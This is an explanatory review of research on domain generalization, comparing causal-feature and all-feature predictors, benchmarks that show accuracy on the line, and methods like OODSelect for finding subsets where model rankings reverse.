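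Three methods score 62.8% in the first domain. In the second, IB-IRM and both versions of TCRI score 62.3%. In each of the three domains, the covariance version of TCRI has the same accuracy under both selection rules, so even using test-domain data to choose the model did not improve accuracy.

Such different methods would be unlikely to agree to within a tenth of a point if they had all learned to recognize the objects. A simple explanation is that these models gave the same answer for nearly every picture. A model that always answers "urban" is right for exactly the share of pictures that are urban, whatever their style. It would also satisfy the independence rule perfectly if its representation were constant.

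Comparing each score with the share of the larger class in that domain would help check whether the models gave the same answer for every picture, but Salaudeen and Koyejo do not report those shares. Four of the seven classes are urban, so the urban share would be 57% if all seven were equally common, but *Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning* notes that the mix of classes differs between PACS domains. The repeated scores make constant answers a serious possibility without proving them. Until someone rules this out, TCRI's 62.3% is poor evidence that it learned to use the content of the pictures instead of their style.

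The covariance version was much less accurate than ERM on the photos, scoring 65.0% compared with 97.6%. ERM had trained on the two mixed domains, where style was linked to the label in opposite ways and so predicted it poorly.

### Adding a fourth domain

In the last experiment, Salaudeen and Koyejo tested how the choice of training domains affects these comparisons. They added one more domain to ColoredMNIST, in two versions. In the first, colour matches the label in 70% of the new domain's images, so when the reversed domain is the test domain, colour and label are linked in the same direction in all the training domains. In the second, colour matches the label in 20% of the images, so one training domain has the opposite link. They selected all models using test-domain data.

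| Accuracy in the reversed domain (10% match) | Extra domain with 70% match | Extra domain with 20% match |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| IRM | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| VREx | 19.5% | 59.4% |
| GroupDRO | 36.4% | 71.4% |
| TCRI (HSIC) | 49.9% | 65.4% |

Adding one domain that reverses the colour link raises ERM's accuracy by 36 points. Salaudeen and Koyejo explain the difference through mixtures of the training domains. No mixture of the domains with 90%, 80% and 70% matches can have a reversed link, but a mixture that gives enough weight to the domain with 20% matches can. They therefore expected ERM to find a domain-general solution in the second version.

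ERM's result only partly supports this. In the second version, colour predicts the correct label in 63% of the pooled training images, so the best classifier for the pooled data would use shape and score 75% in the reversed domain. ERM scored only 52.6%. The test domain is also slightly outside the range of the mixtures, none of which can have a match rate below 20%.

TCRI scores highest in the first version, but its 49.9% is no better than random guessing, even with test-domain data used to choose the model. In the second version, GroupDRO does best and comes close to the ceiling. It gives extra weight to the training domain with the highest loss, which discourages relying on the usual colour link because a classifier that does so performs badly in the domain that reverses it. When a training domain exposes the spurious link this clearly, a method can learn to avoid it without using a causal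 graph.

Salaudeen and Koyejo conclude that when ERM and competing methods score similarly, the training domains may already make ERM sufficient. They therefore focus on data designed to make ERM fail. Terra Incognita is the only one of their three main image datasets that was not designed this way, and whether TCRI or ERM has the higher average there depends on the selection rule.

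## Does restricting a model to causal or stable features pay on real tasks?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models given all the features with models restricted to causal ones. They used 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, with data that wasn't designed to make ordinary training fail. In every task, within the margin of error, the models with all the features were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new ones.

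### Sorting the features

The columns in these data sets have readable meanings, such as age or occupation. Nastl and Hardt could therefore consult medical and social research, and in some cases a doctor, about what causes what. They sorted features by three rules:

- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the label and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The arguably causal set contains all the causal features, plus those that probably affect the label but may also be affected by it, and those with a plausible but uncertain effect.
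- A feature is anticausal if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

In the diabetes task, for example, sex, education, marital status and past smoking count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal.

| Task | What separates the domains | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
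|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Income | US region | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Unemployment | Level of education | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a range of standard methods with 50 settings each. They kept the models with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, as a real user would have to.

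### More features, higher accuracy

The arguably causal features also did at least as well as the smaller causal set in all 16 tasks, again up to the margin of error. The differences varied greatly in size between tasks. The plotted accuracies in the new domain span less than two percentage points on diabetes, even counting a constant guess, and roughly 20 on income.

Restricting models to causal features generally did not make their accuracy more stable across domains either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly more from the training domains to the new one with causal features than with all features. The drop was smaller only when predicting death in hospital, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome.

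Adding anticausal features, which are effects of the label, to the causal features raised accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. This happened even though the anticausal features alone predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains and, in two of the tasks, did extremely badly in the new domain.

Automatic methods did no better than the experts' choices. In the eight tasks with enough training domains for causal methods such as IRM, none of these methods outperformed standard training with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from conditional independences, found causes in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause, though this is surely an effect.

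Nastl and Hardt then checked whether mistakes in the sorting could explain the results. They removed the causal features one at a time, added the remaining features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. They also repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. They trained about 510,000 models in total, including those for these checks.

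The only exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will solve a problem in an online tutoring program. Some subsets beat the full set in new schools, and all of them lacked the feature that records which skill the problem tests. That skill clearly affects whether the pupil succeeds, so the exception does not favour causal features either. Nastl and Hardt don't explain it. Perhaps schools teach skills in different orders, so the same skill is easy at one school and hard at another. The model would then have the skill but not the teaching order that changes its effect, like a model that has rainfall but not fertiliser.

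These checks cover small mistakes in sorting the features, but not the possibility that the data omit important causes. The causal set for death in hospital contains only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. In seven tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the more common label. The comparison with arguably causal features is fairer, but in some tasks that set includes almost every feature, such as 39 of the 40 in the sepsis task.

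### Did the data meet the theory's conditions?

The theory guarantees stable predictions only if the model uses all of the label's direct causes and the mechanism that produces the label stays the same across domains. Machlanski and colleagues argue that the benchmark violated these conditions. For the three tasks with the largest performance gaps between causal features and all features (income, public health coverage and voting), they examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's link to the label differed between domains. Many causal and arguably causal features, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those that shifted most. Many non-causal features barely shifted, so a model that used them gained reliable information.

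Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified these features or lacked data on hidden confounders. But the measurements score features one at a time, and the link between one cause and the label can change simply because that cause's relation to another cause changes. A large shift therefore shows that a feature is risky to use without the other causes, but the feature may still be a cause.

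Some of the domains make the problem worse. In the hypertension task, the training data exclude people who are overweight or obese, and the test data contain only them. Nastl and Hardt list obesity among the probable causes of hypertension, so the domain affects the label directly, and a model cannot learn the effect of obesity from data without obese people.

The earlier simulation by Machlanski and colleagues, in which the link between the non-causal features and the label reverses, can also show how large a shift has to be before the causal feature alone predicts better. Its label is

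y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features and the noise has variance 1. Training uses s = 1, and the reversal sets s = −1.

For the cases in between, suppose all the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and write B for the sum of the squared weights in b. The squared error is 1 + s²B with x alone and 1 + (1 − s)²B with all features. The two are equal at s = ½, so using all features gives a lower error unless the link loses at least half its strength. If the link reverses completely (s = −1), the error above 1 is four times as large with all features as with x alone.

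The two sides disagree less than it seems. Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory, and that its assumptions probably fail in data of this kind. They add that social scientists rarely expect an effect to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Machlanski and colleagues give a plausible reason for the results, but they don't identify a set of causal features that would have done better on any of the 16 tasks.

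They also criticize Nastl and Hardt for not testing whether features were stable before including them. A user could test stability only across training domains, and half of the tasks have too few of these for methods that compare domains. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about the practical policy of letting experts pick the likely causes from the available columns and dropping the rest. It provides little evidence about what would happen with a complete set of causes and an unchanged mechanism.

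Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all features may work best because the domains are positive reweightings of one another, so the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the others. This is correct if the weights depend only on the features, so that a new region just has more people of some kinds. If the weights also depend on the label, the more likely label for a given kind of person can change.

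Causal reasoning may help in predicting the risk of death from pneumonia. In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on those records could wrongly recommend treating them at home, without that care.

### Hidden causes and a rerun with five methods

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the label. They reran the comparison on eight of the data sets with five training methods, averaging over five random settings of each. Their slides, *When Shifts Happen*, for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, give the accuracy in new domains. Beside the main theorem, the slides cite *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, an ICLR paper by the same first author.

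| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With every method, models trained on all features did better than models trained on only the causal set. But with three of the five methods, models trained on the arguably causal set did better than those trained on all features, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Dropping features that clearly do not affect the label may therefore do no harm, and may help slightly with some methods. Keeping only the features that are certain to be causes hurts performance much more.

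To explain these results, Reddy and colleagues split the information that a prediction Ŷ gives about the label into six terms:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | e) − ½I(Φ; e | Y) + ½I(Y; e) + ½I(Φ; e) − ½I(Y; e | Φ) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term, conditional informativeness, measures how much the representation Φ reveals about the label within each domain. The fifth, concept shift, measures how much the relation between Φ and the label differs between domains. The last term measures the information in Φ that the prediction does not use.

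The "sign consistency" measure is how often a term changes in the helpful direction when moving to a larger set of features improves accuracy. Concept shift did so in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the method. Conditional informativeness did so in 89% of cases for XGBoost and in 64% to 78% for the other methods.

The measure counts directions but ignores sizes. Some agreement is also automatic, because adding a column can never reduce the information the inputs contain about the label within a domain. A bigger problem is that the estimates of concept shift for seven of the eight data sets lie between 1.88 and 2.13, although concept shift cannot exceed one bit for a yes/no label.

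The main theorem is also wrong as stated. According to it, the four middle terms cancel if a hidden confounder affects both X and Y and one of them causes the other. Suppose the hidden variable U is always 1 in one domain and always 0 in another of equal size, with X := U and Y := X · U. In the pooled data, X predicts Y perfectly and gives one bit of information about it. Within each domain neither variable changes, so conditional informativeness is zero and the middle terms must add up to one bit instead of cancelling. The proof relies on open paths to show that one term is at least as large as another, but d-separation shows only whether variables can be dependent, not how strongly.

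Their point about proxies does not need the theorem. Suppose that rainfall and unrecorded soil quality determine the harvest:

Y := rainfall + soil

Adding a non-causal feature can make a model both more accurate and less sensitive to a change of domain. Suppose the price of farmland equals soil quality plus noise with variance 0.25, and has no effect on the harvest. In training, soil quality has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of rainfall. A predictor that uses only rainfall has a squared error of 1. Adding the land price with its best weight, 0.8, reduces the error to 0.2. If average soil quality is 2 units higher in a new region, the error rises to 5 with rainfall alone, but only to 0.36 with both features. This benefit requires land prices to reflect soil quality in the same way in the new region. Reddy and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulations where they added proxies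 for a hidden confounder.

### When the shift has a limited size

A user may know more about the next domain than a benchmark average can tell them, such as roughly how far it will differ from the training data. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes of skin cancer, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

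Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ := Y + noise

X₄ := Y + noise

The causes and all the noise terms have variance 1. The new domain adds t to the equations for X₁, X₂ and X₃, so X₄ is a stable effect of Y and X₃ is an unstable one. For linear models trained on the original domain, the squared errors in the new domain are:

| Features in the model | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
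| X₁ | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The full model predicts better than the best stable model until t reaches about 1.22 standard deviations of the noise, and better than the model that uses only the causes until t reaches about 2.45. The earlier Gaussian system had the same kind of crossover.

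Using only X₁ is the worst choice at every t, but invariant causal prediction would select it if the training domains differed only in X₁. This is because every set containing X₁ would then pass the invariance test, and X₁ is the only feature common to all of these sets.

Kostin and colleagues prove a general version for linear systems in which the new domain adds shifts of strength t to some variables. If a set of features d-separates the label from the domain, the error of a model using that set does not change. For any other set, the error grows in proportion to t², unless the coefficients cancel. Stable features are therefore a better choice than all features if large shifts are possible, but a worse one if the shift is certain to be small.

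Users unsure whether to use all features or only causal ones can also compromise with anchor regression, a method for linear systems that Reddy and colleagues describe as a balance between the two.

### A few labelled examples from the new domain

Kostin and colleagues mainly study the case where a user has many labelled examples from the old domain and a few from the new one. The user trains one model on the old data for each plausible set of features, then uses the new labels to choose between the models.

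The procedure first trains a model on some of the new labels alone and discards candidates that differ too much from it. It then combines the remaining candidates, discards those far from the combination, and repeats. With high probability, the resulting model's error exceeds that of the best linear model for the new domain by at most the smaller of two quantities, up to constants. One is d/n, the usual extra error of a model trained only on n new examples with d features. The other is the extra error of the best candidate, plus terms for limited old data and for other candidates too close to reject. The guarantee requires bounded data and a minimum number of new labels that grows with d.

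The number of labels needed to choose depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between two candidates in the new domain. About 1/Δ labels are enough to choose well, again up to constants and above that minimum. Kostin and colleagues also prove that with far fewer labels, no algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error on the order of Δ. Ordinary validation, which picks the candidate with the lowest error on the new labels, may need about 1/Δ² labels.

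In the skin cancer example, the full model and the best stable one differ by 0.28 at t = 2 but by only 0.02 at t = 1.3. Telling them apart takes about 13 times as many labels at t = 1.3 as at t = 2, but choosing the wrong one at t = 1.3 also does little harm.

Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidates. In simulations of this example with only four labels from the new domain, the procedure did worse than the best stable model at medium shifts, and longer lists of candidates made it even worse. Eight labels removed much of the difference. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, invariance tests rejected every subset, so they had to keep all 512 as candidates. For a user who can label even a few cases in the new domain, using those labels to choose among candidates is a better plan than committing to the causal features in advance.

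### When the label's own mechanism changes

Reddy and colleagues point out that American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. Two households with the same income and size can therefore receive different decisions in different states. Because the mechanism that determines the label changes with the domain, even a complete list of causes would not give a stable prediction.

Goddard and Xiang designed their method for such cases. It extends the earlier swab-test calculation, which uses a stable effect of the label and unlabelled data from the new domain. Let x stand for the other features, let p(x) be the unknown probability of a positive label, and let g₁(x) and g₀(x) be the average value of the stable effect for positive and negative cases. The average over all cases with features x is

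m(x) = g₁(x) p(x) + g₀(x) (1 − p(x)),

so

p(x) = (m(x) − g₀(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₀(x)).

The training data give g₁ and g₀, and the new unlabelled data give m. Goddard and Xiang prove that the method works if x contains all the other direct causes of the stable effect and no descendants of the label. It does not need all the causes of the label. If the label has L classes, the method needs L − 1 stable effects whose averages differ enough between classes for the equations to have a unique solution.

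The method is fragile when the denominator is small. If a test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, an error of 2 percentage points in the measured share of positive tests changes the estimated share of ill people by 2.5 points. If those rates are 55% and 45%, the same error changes the estimate by 20 points. Goddard and Xiang's bound on the test error includes terms for such estimation errors, for departures from invariance, and for the limited size of the unlabelled sample.

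In simulations with two classes and one stable effect, their method reached about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. They designed these simulations to suit the method: the coefficients linking the causes to the label were positive in training and negative in the test domain, while the stable effect's mechanism never changed. The results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real data contain a stable effect. If a user expects the label's mechanism to change, the label's causes alone will not be enough, so the user also needs a stable effect of the label.

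### Relearning the unstable features

Unlabelled data from the new domain can also make unstable features useful. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, Eastwood and colleagues showed in 2023 that unstable features can improve predictions if they are informative about the label and independent of the stable features given the label. Their method uses the unlabelled data to adjust to the shift.

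The coloured digits show why this independence helps. A classifier that uses only shape is right for 75% of images with either label. In the reversed test domain, only 10% of red images have label 1, but the user doesn't know this. Let p be that unknown share. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so the shape classifier is also right 75% of the time among red images, and the share of them that it labels 1 is

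0.75p + 0.25(1 − p).

The user can measure this share without true labels. It is 30%, which gives p = 10%, so red indicates label 0 in this domain. The same calculation shows that green indicates label 1. Predicting from colour gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape alone.

The calculation fails if the shape classifier is no better than chance, because the measured share then doesn't depend on p. It also gives wrong answers if shape and colour are dependent given the label, as in the fully informative graph, where the domain-general feature directly affects the spurious one. Reddy and colleagues note that ordinary training remained competitive with Eastwood and colleagues' method on a real medical data set not built for this problem.

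This gives users who will have unlabelled data a reason to record unstable features instead of deleting them. The model still needs stable features to begin with, and must rely on them alone until enough new data arrive.

### When someone chooses the change

Nastl and Hardt's tasks contain no people who change their behaviour in response to the model. Kühne and colleagues study a game in which an opponent does. The predictor's owner commits to a function f, and the opponent, after seeing f, chooses an intervention that suits its own goals. The owner knows which features the opponent can change, but may not know what the opponent wants.

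Kühne and colleagues study the stable blanket described earlier, which here leaves out every effect of the label that the opponent can influence. They prove that for two kinds of opponent, a predictor based on this set has no more error after the opponent's move than one based on the direct causes alone. The first kind wants to maximize the owner's error. The second wants a high or low prediction but faces a penalty for changing features, like a driver who wants a lower insurance premium. For opponents with other goals, the direct causes can be the better choice.

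The owner does not have to foresee every manipulation. The opponent can make a feature depend on new inputs, such as by choosing a car's colour according to the driver's age, without changing the stable blanket. This holds as long as the new inputs do not include the label, a manipulable effect of the label or anything downstream of such an effect, and no feature ends up depending on itself.

Kühne and colleagues also played the game on the light tunnel, the laboratory device with a lamp and sensors. The opponent tried to lower the average prediction by choosing from up to 49 settings. It succeeded only against the predictor that used all the sensors, which also had the largest error when the opponent had many settings to choose from. An insurer or a benefits office in this position has good reason to leave out effects that applicants can easily change, even if they improve accuracy on past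 records.

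## When does a test reveal that a model relies on spurious features?

The causal argument predicts that models relying on spurious features will do badly in some new domains, yet ordinary training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) does well on most benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed and compared nine algorithms on its seven data sets. Carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on all seven. In Nastl and Hardt's tabular tasks, models that used every available feature did best in new domains.

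Other researchers compared many models on the same pair of domains and found that models that were more accurate in the training domain were usually also more accurate in the new one. Many researchers took this pattern, called accuracy on the line, as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare in practice.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain the pattern differently in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most benchmarks contain shifts that do not penalize a model for using spurious features, so these benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing those features. They call such benchmarks misspecified and derive conditions under which a shift does reveal that a model relies on them. In their 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, they explain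 that the spurious link must reverse in the new domain, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

### How far is far enough?

We can work out the threshold in a simple case. Suppose the label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a classifier sees an animal's shape and the greenness of the ground:

shape := Y + N(0, 1)

ground := mY + N(0, v)

Here v is a variance. In training, m = 1 and v = 1, and only m and v can change in a new domain. The classifier predicts the sign of shape + w · ground, with w ≥ 0. When Y = 1, this score has mean 1 + wm and variance 1 + w²v, so the classifier is right with probability

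Φ((1 + wm) / √(1 + w²v)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The case Y = −1 gives the same result. A classifier that ignores the ground has w = 0 and is right Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time in every domain. Using the ground therefore lowers accuracy in the new domain if and only if

1 + wm < √(1 + w²v).

If the link disappears or reverses (m ≤ 0), the inequality holds for every positive w, because the left side is at most 1 and the right side is greater than 1. If the link only weakens, whether the inequality holds depends on w. At w = 1, the best weight in training, and with unchanged noise, the ground does harm only if m falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If m stays at 1, the ground does harm only if the variance of the noise more than triples.

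The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers when the noise stays the same.

| Weight on ground (w) | Training (m = 1) | Weaker link (m = 0.8) | No link (m = 0) | Reversed link (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 87.8% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When the link is weaker than in training, the classifiers rank in the same order as they did in training, and the one that relies most on the ground is the most accurate. A researcher who ran only this test would see accuracy on the line and conclude that ERM is fine. When the link is absent or reversed, the ranking is the opposite.

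A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reversed the relationship between colour and label, which agreed 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. ERM's accuracy fell from close to 99% in training to 14% in the test, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% in both.

Between the two extremes, the points can form a curve. At m = 0.3, accuracy in the new domain rises from 84.1% to about 85% as w goes from 0 to 0.25, then falls to 82.1% at w = 1. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), Liang and colleagues compared accuracy across subgroups of the data and found a similar, moon-shaped curve when there was a spurious correlation.

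Their result also matters to users who have no labels from the new domain. They can estimate accuracy there from how often pairs of models agree, because agreement normally follows the same line as accuracy. With a spurious correlation, agreement lay above accuracy, so the estimate would be too high. This is probably because two models that both rely on the background will agree even when both are wrong.

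### Accuracy on the line is not proof of a bad test

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that a benchmark meeting their conditions should not show a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies. This holds for the classifiers in the table, which differ only in how much they use the ground, but real models also differ in how well they recognize shapes.

Suppose three models all give the ground a weight of 0.5, but their measurements of shape have noise with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. The correlation between the ground and the label then reverses.

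| Noise in shape | Training | New domain | New domain, ignoring the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.3% | 76.0% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 76.7% | 59.6% | 69.1% |

Relying on the ground severely lowers each model's accuracy in this test, by 9 to 22 percentage points. But the models that are more accurate in training are still more accurate in the new domain. The three points lie exactly on a rising line on the scale researchers normally use for these plots, which applies the inverse of Φ to each accuracy.

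The formal definition of accuracy on the line requires the relation to hold for all models, and here the relation would fail if we added a model that ignored the ground. An audit can only use existing models. If these all rely on the spurious feature to a similar degree, we learn little about the test from accuracy on the line.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, raise a related problem with the studies that found no trade-off. They show that inverse correlations occur on real data and are easy to overlook, partly because researchers often choose models by their accuracy in the training domains. In the first table, this rule always picks w = 1, so a researcher who kept only the selected models would never see the ones that do better after a reversal.

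### What the audit found

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined data sets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with distribution shifts from real applications. Most of the data sets showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were suitable for testing robustness to spurious features. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they also applied their framework to Civil Comments, a set of two million public comments from news sites, and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well as images.

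Earlier work had reached similar conclusions by examining how the data sets were built. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, of the DomainBed data sets, only the coloured digits create an explicit spurious link between domain and label. In a WILDS set of satellite photos, land-use labels occur at different rates in Africa and other regions, but the test photos come from later years, and the correlation does not reverse. Waterbirds, a popular set of birds on land and water backgrounds, has a spurious correlation but no unseen test domain.

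In *OoD-Bench* (2022), Ye and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the new domain contains features that the training data lacked, such as a new drawing style. In a correlation shift, familiar features relate differently to the label. They suggest that mixing up the two helps explain why specialized methods seemed no better than ERM. A method that removes unstable correlations has no obvious advantage when the problem is an unfamiliar drawing style.

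ERM can also do well because the training domains are varied. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a causal assumption about the data, the best ERM solution corresponds to an invariant predictor. It also reports that learned regression models approach the true one when the shift between training domains is large. In the earlier Gaussian system, raising the noise on the spurious feature in the second training domain from 0.2 to 2 would cut ERM's weight on that feature from 0.71 to 0.03. This is why ERM improved so much on the coloured digits when Salaudeen and Koyejo added a training domain with the opposite colour link.

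For future benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues propose looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. For example, a phone that stays at home on weekdays may once have been a good sign that its owner was unemployed. During the lockdowns of 2020, many employed people stayed at home too, so data from that year could expose a model that relied on this sign. But lockdowns also put people out of work, which changes the mechanism that produces the label. A model that used only causes might also fail, and the drop in accuracy would not show which kind of feature was responsible.

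### Finding subsets where the pattern reverses

A benchmark can show accuracy on the line overall even if some of its examples punish spurious features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such examples. It has three steps:

1. Train many models on the training domains and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from those domains.
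2. Record which models classify each example from the new domain correctly.
3. Choose S examples so that accuracy on them has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy in the training domains.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The method instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and adds a penalty if they do not sum to S:

correlation + λ(S − sum of weights)²

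Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set. The image models ranged from old networks to vision transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. They count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. For each of five test sets, the table gives the largest reversed subset they list. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, while rank correlation uses only the order of the models and is less sensitive to outliers.

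| New domain | Examples | Pearson, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Pearson, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
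| Terra Incognita, one camera site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |

The largest reversed subset made up 30% of the new domain in VLCS, a collection of object photos, but only 6% in PACS, where the new domain was sketches.

For hospital 5, the models have a negative Pearson correlation but a positive rank correlation on the 60,000 selected slides. A few unusual models probably cause the negative Pearson value. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, but this is not true for hospital 5. The largest subset they list for that hospital with both correlations below −0.3 has 15,000 slides, or 10% of the total.

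### Could the selection create the effect?

OODSelect picks examples because they produce a negative correlation, so finding one is expected. With thousands of examples to choose from, some will favour the weaker models by luck. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore split the models into three groups, using 60% to select the examples, 20% to choose the method's settings and the remaining 20% to measure the correlations in the table. A correlation due to luck specific to the first group would not carry over to the last.

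They also made several other checks:

- Random subsets of the same size usually kept a strong positive correlation.
- The examples that most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, at least in small subsets.
- The examples that looked least like the training data, as measured by the image-text model CLIP, often had a positive correlation.
- On the chest X-rays, the reversal persisted when the models used for selection and for testing came from different families of architecture, although the strength of the correlation changed.

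These checks make it very unlikely that the reversals are pure chance, but they do not show that spurious features cause them. The researchers tested new models on the same examples, so any fixed property of an example that makes better models fail on it, such as a wrong label, will also produce reversals in the new models.

Suppose a two-class test contains some mislabelled pictures. A model that recognizes 90% of animals correctly will agree with only 10% of the wrong labels, while a model that recognizes 70% will agree with 30%. The better model therefore scores worse on these pictures, even if it uses no spurious feature. The check on the most misclassified examples does not rule out this effect. An example that every model gets wrong cannot affect the correlation, but a mislabelled picture can if weaker models sometimes agree with its wrong label. For hospital 5, the 2,500 most misclassified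 slides had a rank correlation of −0.74.

The ranking of two models can also reverse on a large subset without a large loss of accuracy. Adding 1,000 mislabelled pictures to 54,000 that both models classify correctly gives a subset of 55,000 on which the weaker model scores 98.7% and the stronger one 98.4%. The order has reversed, but the difference is about a third of a percentage point. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That figure describes how the models ranked and doesn't measure how many more patients they misdiagnosed.

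The medical records that come with the chest X-rays help show what the selected examples have in common. In the subset, 39% of X-rays had no finding, compared with 38% overall, so the subset was not just a different mix of labels. A condition recorded as "Pleural Other" appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of all the X-rays, and sex, race and the presence of support devices also differed. These differences are statistically significant, but a gap of seven points is modest. At the camera site, the subset contained more infrared pictures and more pictures of partly hidden bobcats, while the excluded pictures looked more like the training data.

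The researchers also asked AI models how the selected images differed from the rest. For the camera-trap images, the answers included frost and motion blur, but the researchers judged the method unreliable. A better test would be to collect new X-rays of patients with the suspected characteristics, have doctors confirm the labels, and see whether the ranking still reverses.

The preprint abstract of *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* says the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. The NeurIPS abstract says only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

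### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

Wrong labels in the training data can also make accuracy in a new domain fall as accuracy on the training distribution rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on coloured digits until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less strongly linked to the label. Networks with higher accuracy on the training distribution did better on this test when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

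They repeated the experiment with more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region correlated with the label. They corrupted labels with probability 0.5, an extreme amount of noise.

| Training labels | Did the models fit every label? | Correlation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | positive |
| Noisy | yes | negative |
| Noisy | no | positive, but weaker |

To fit a mislabelled picture, a model has to use something that distinguishes the picture from correctly labelled ones, such as a patch of cloud. Sanyal and colleagues use the term "nuisance features" for features that have no bearing on the label. Each may have little influence on its own, but their effects add up when the domain changes.

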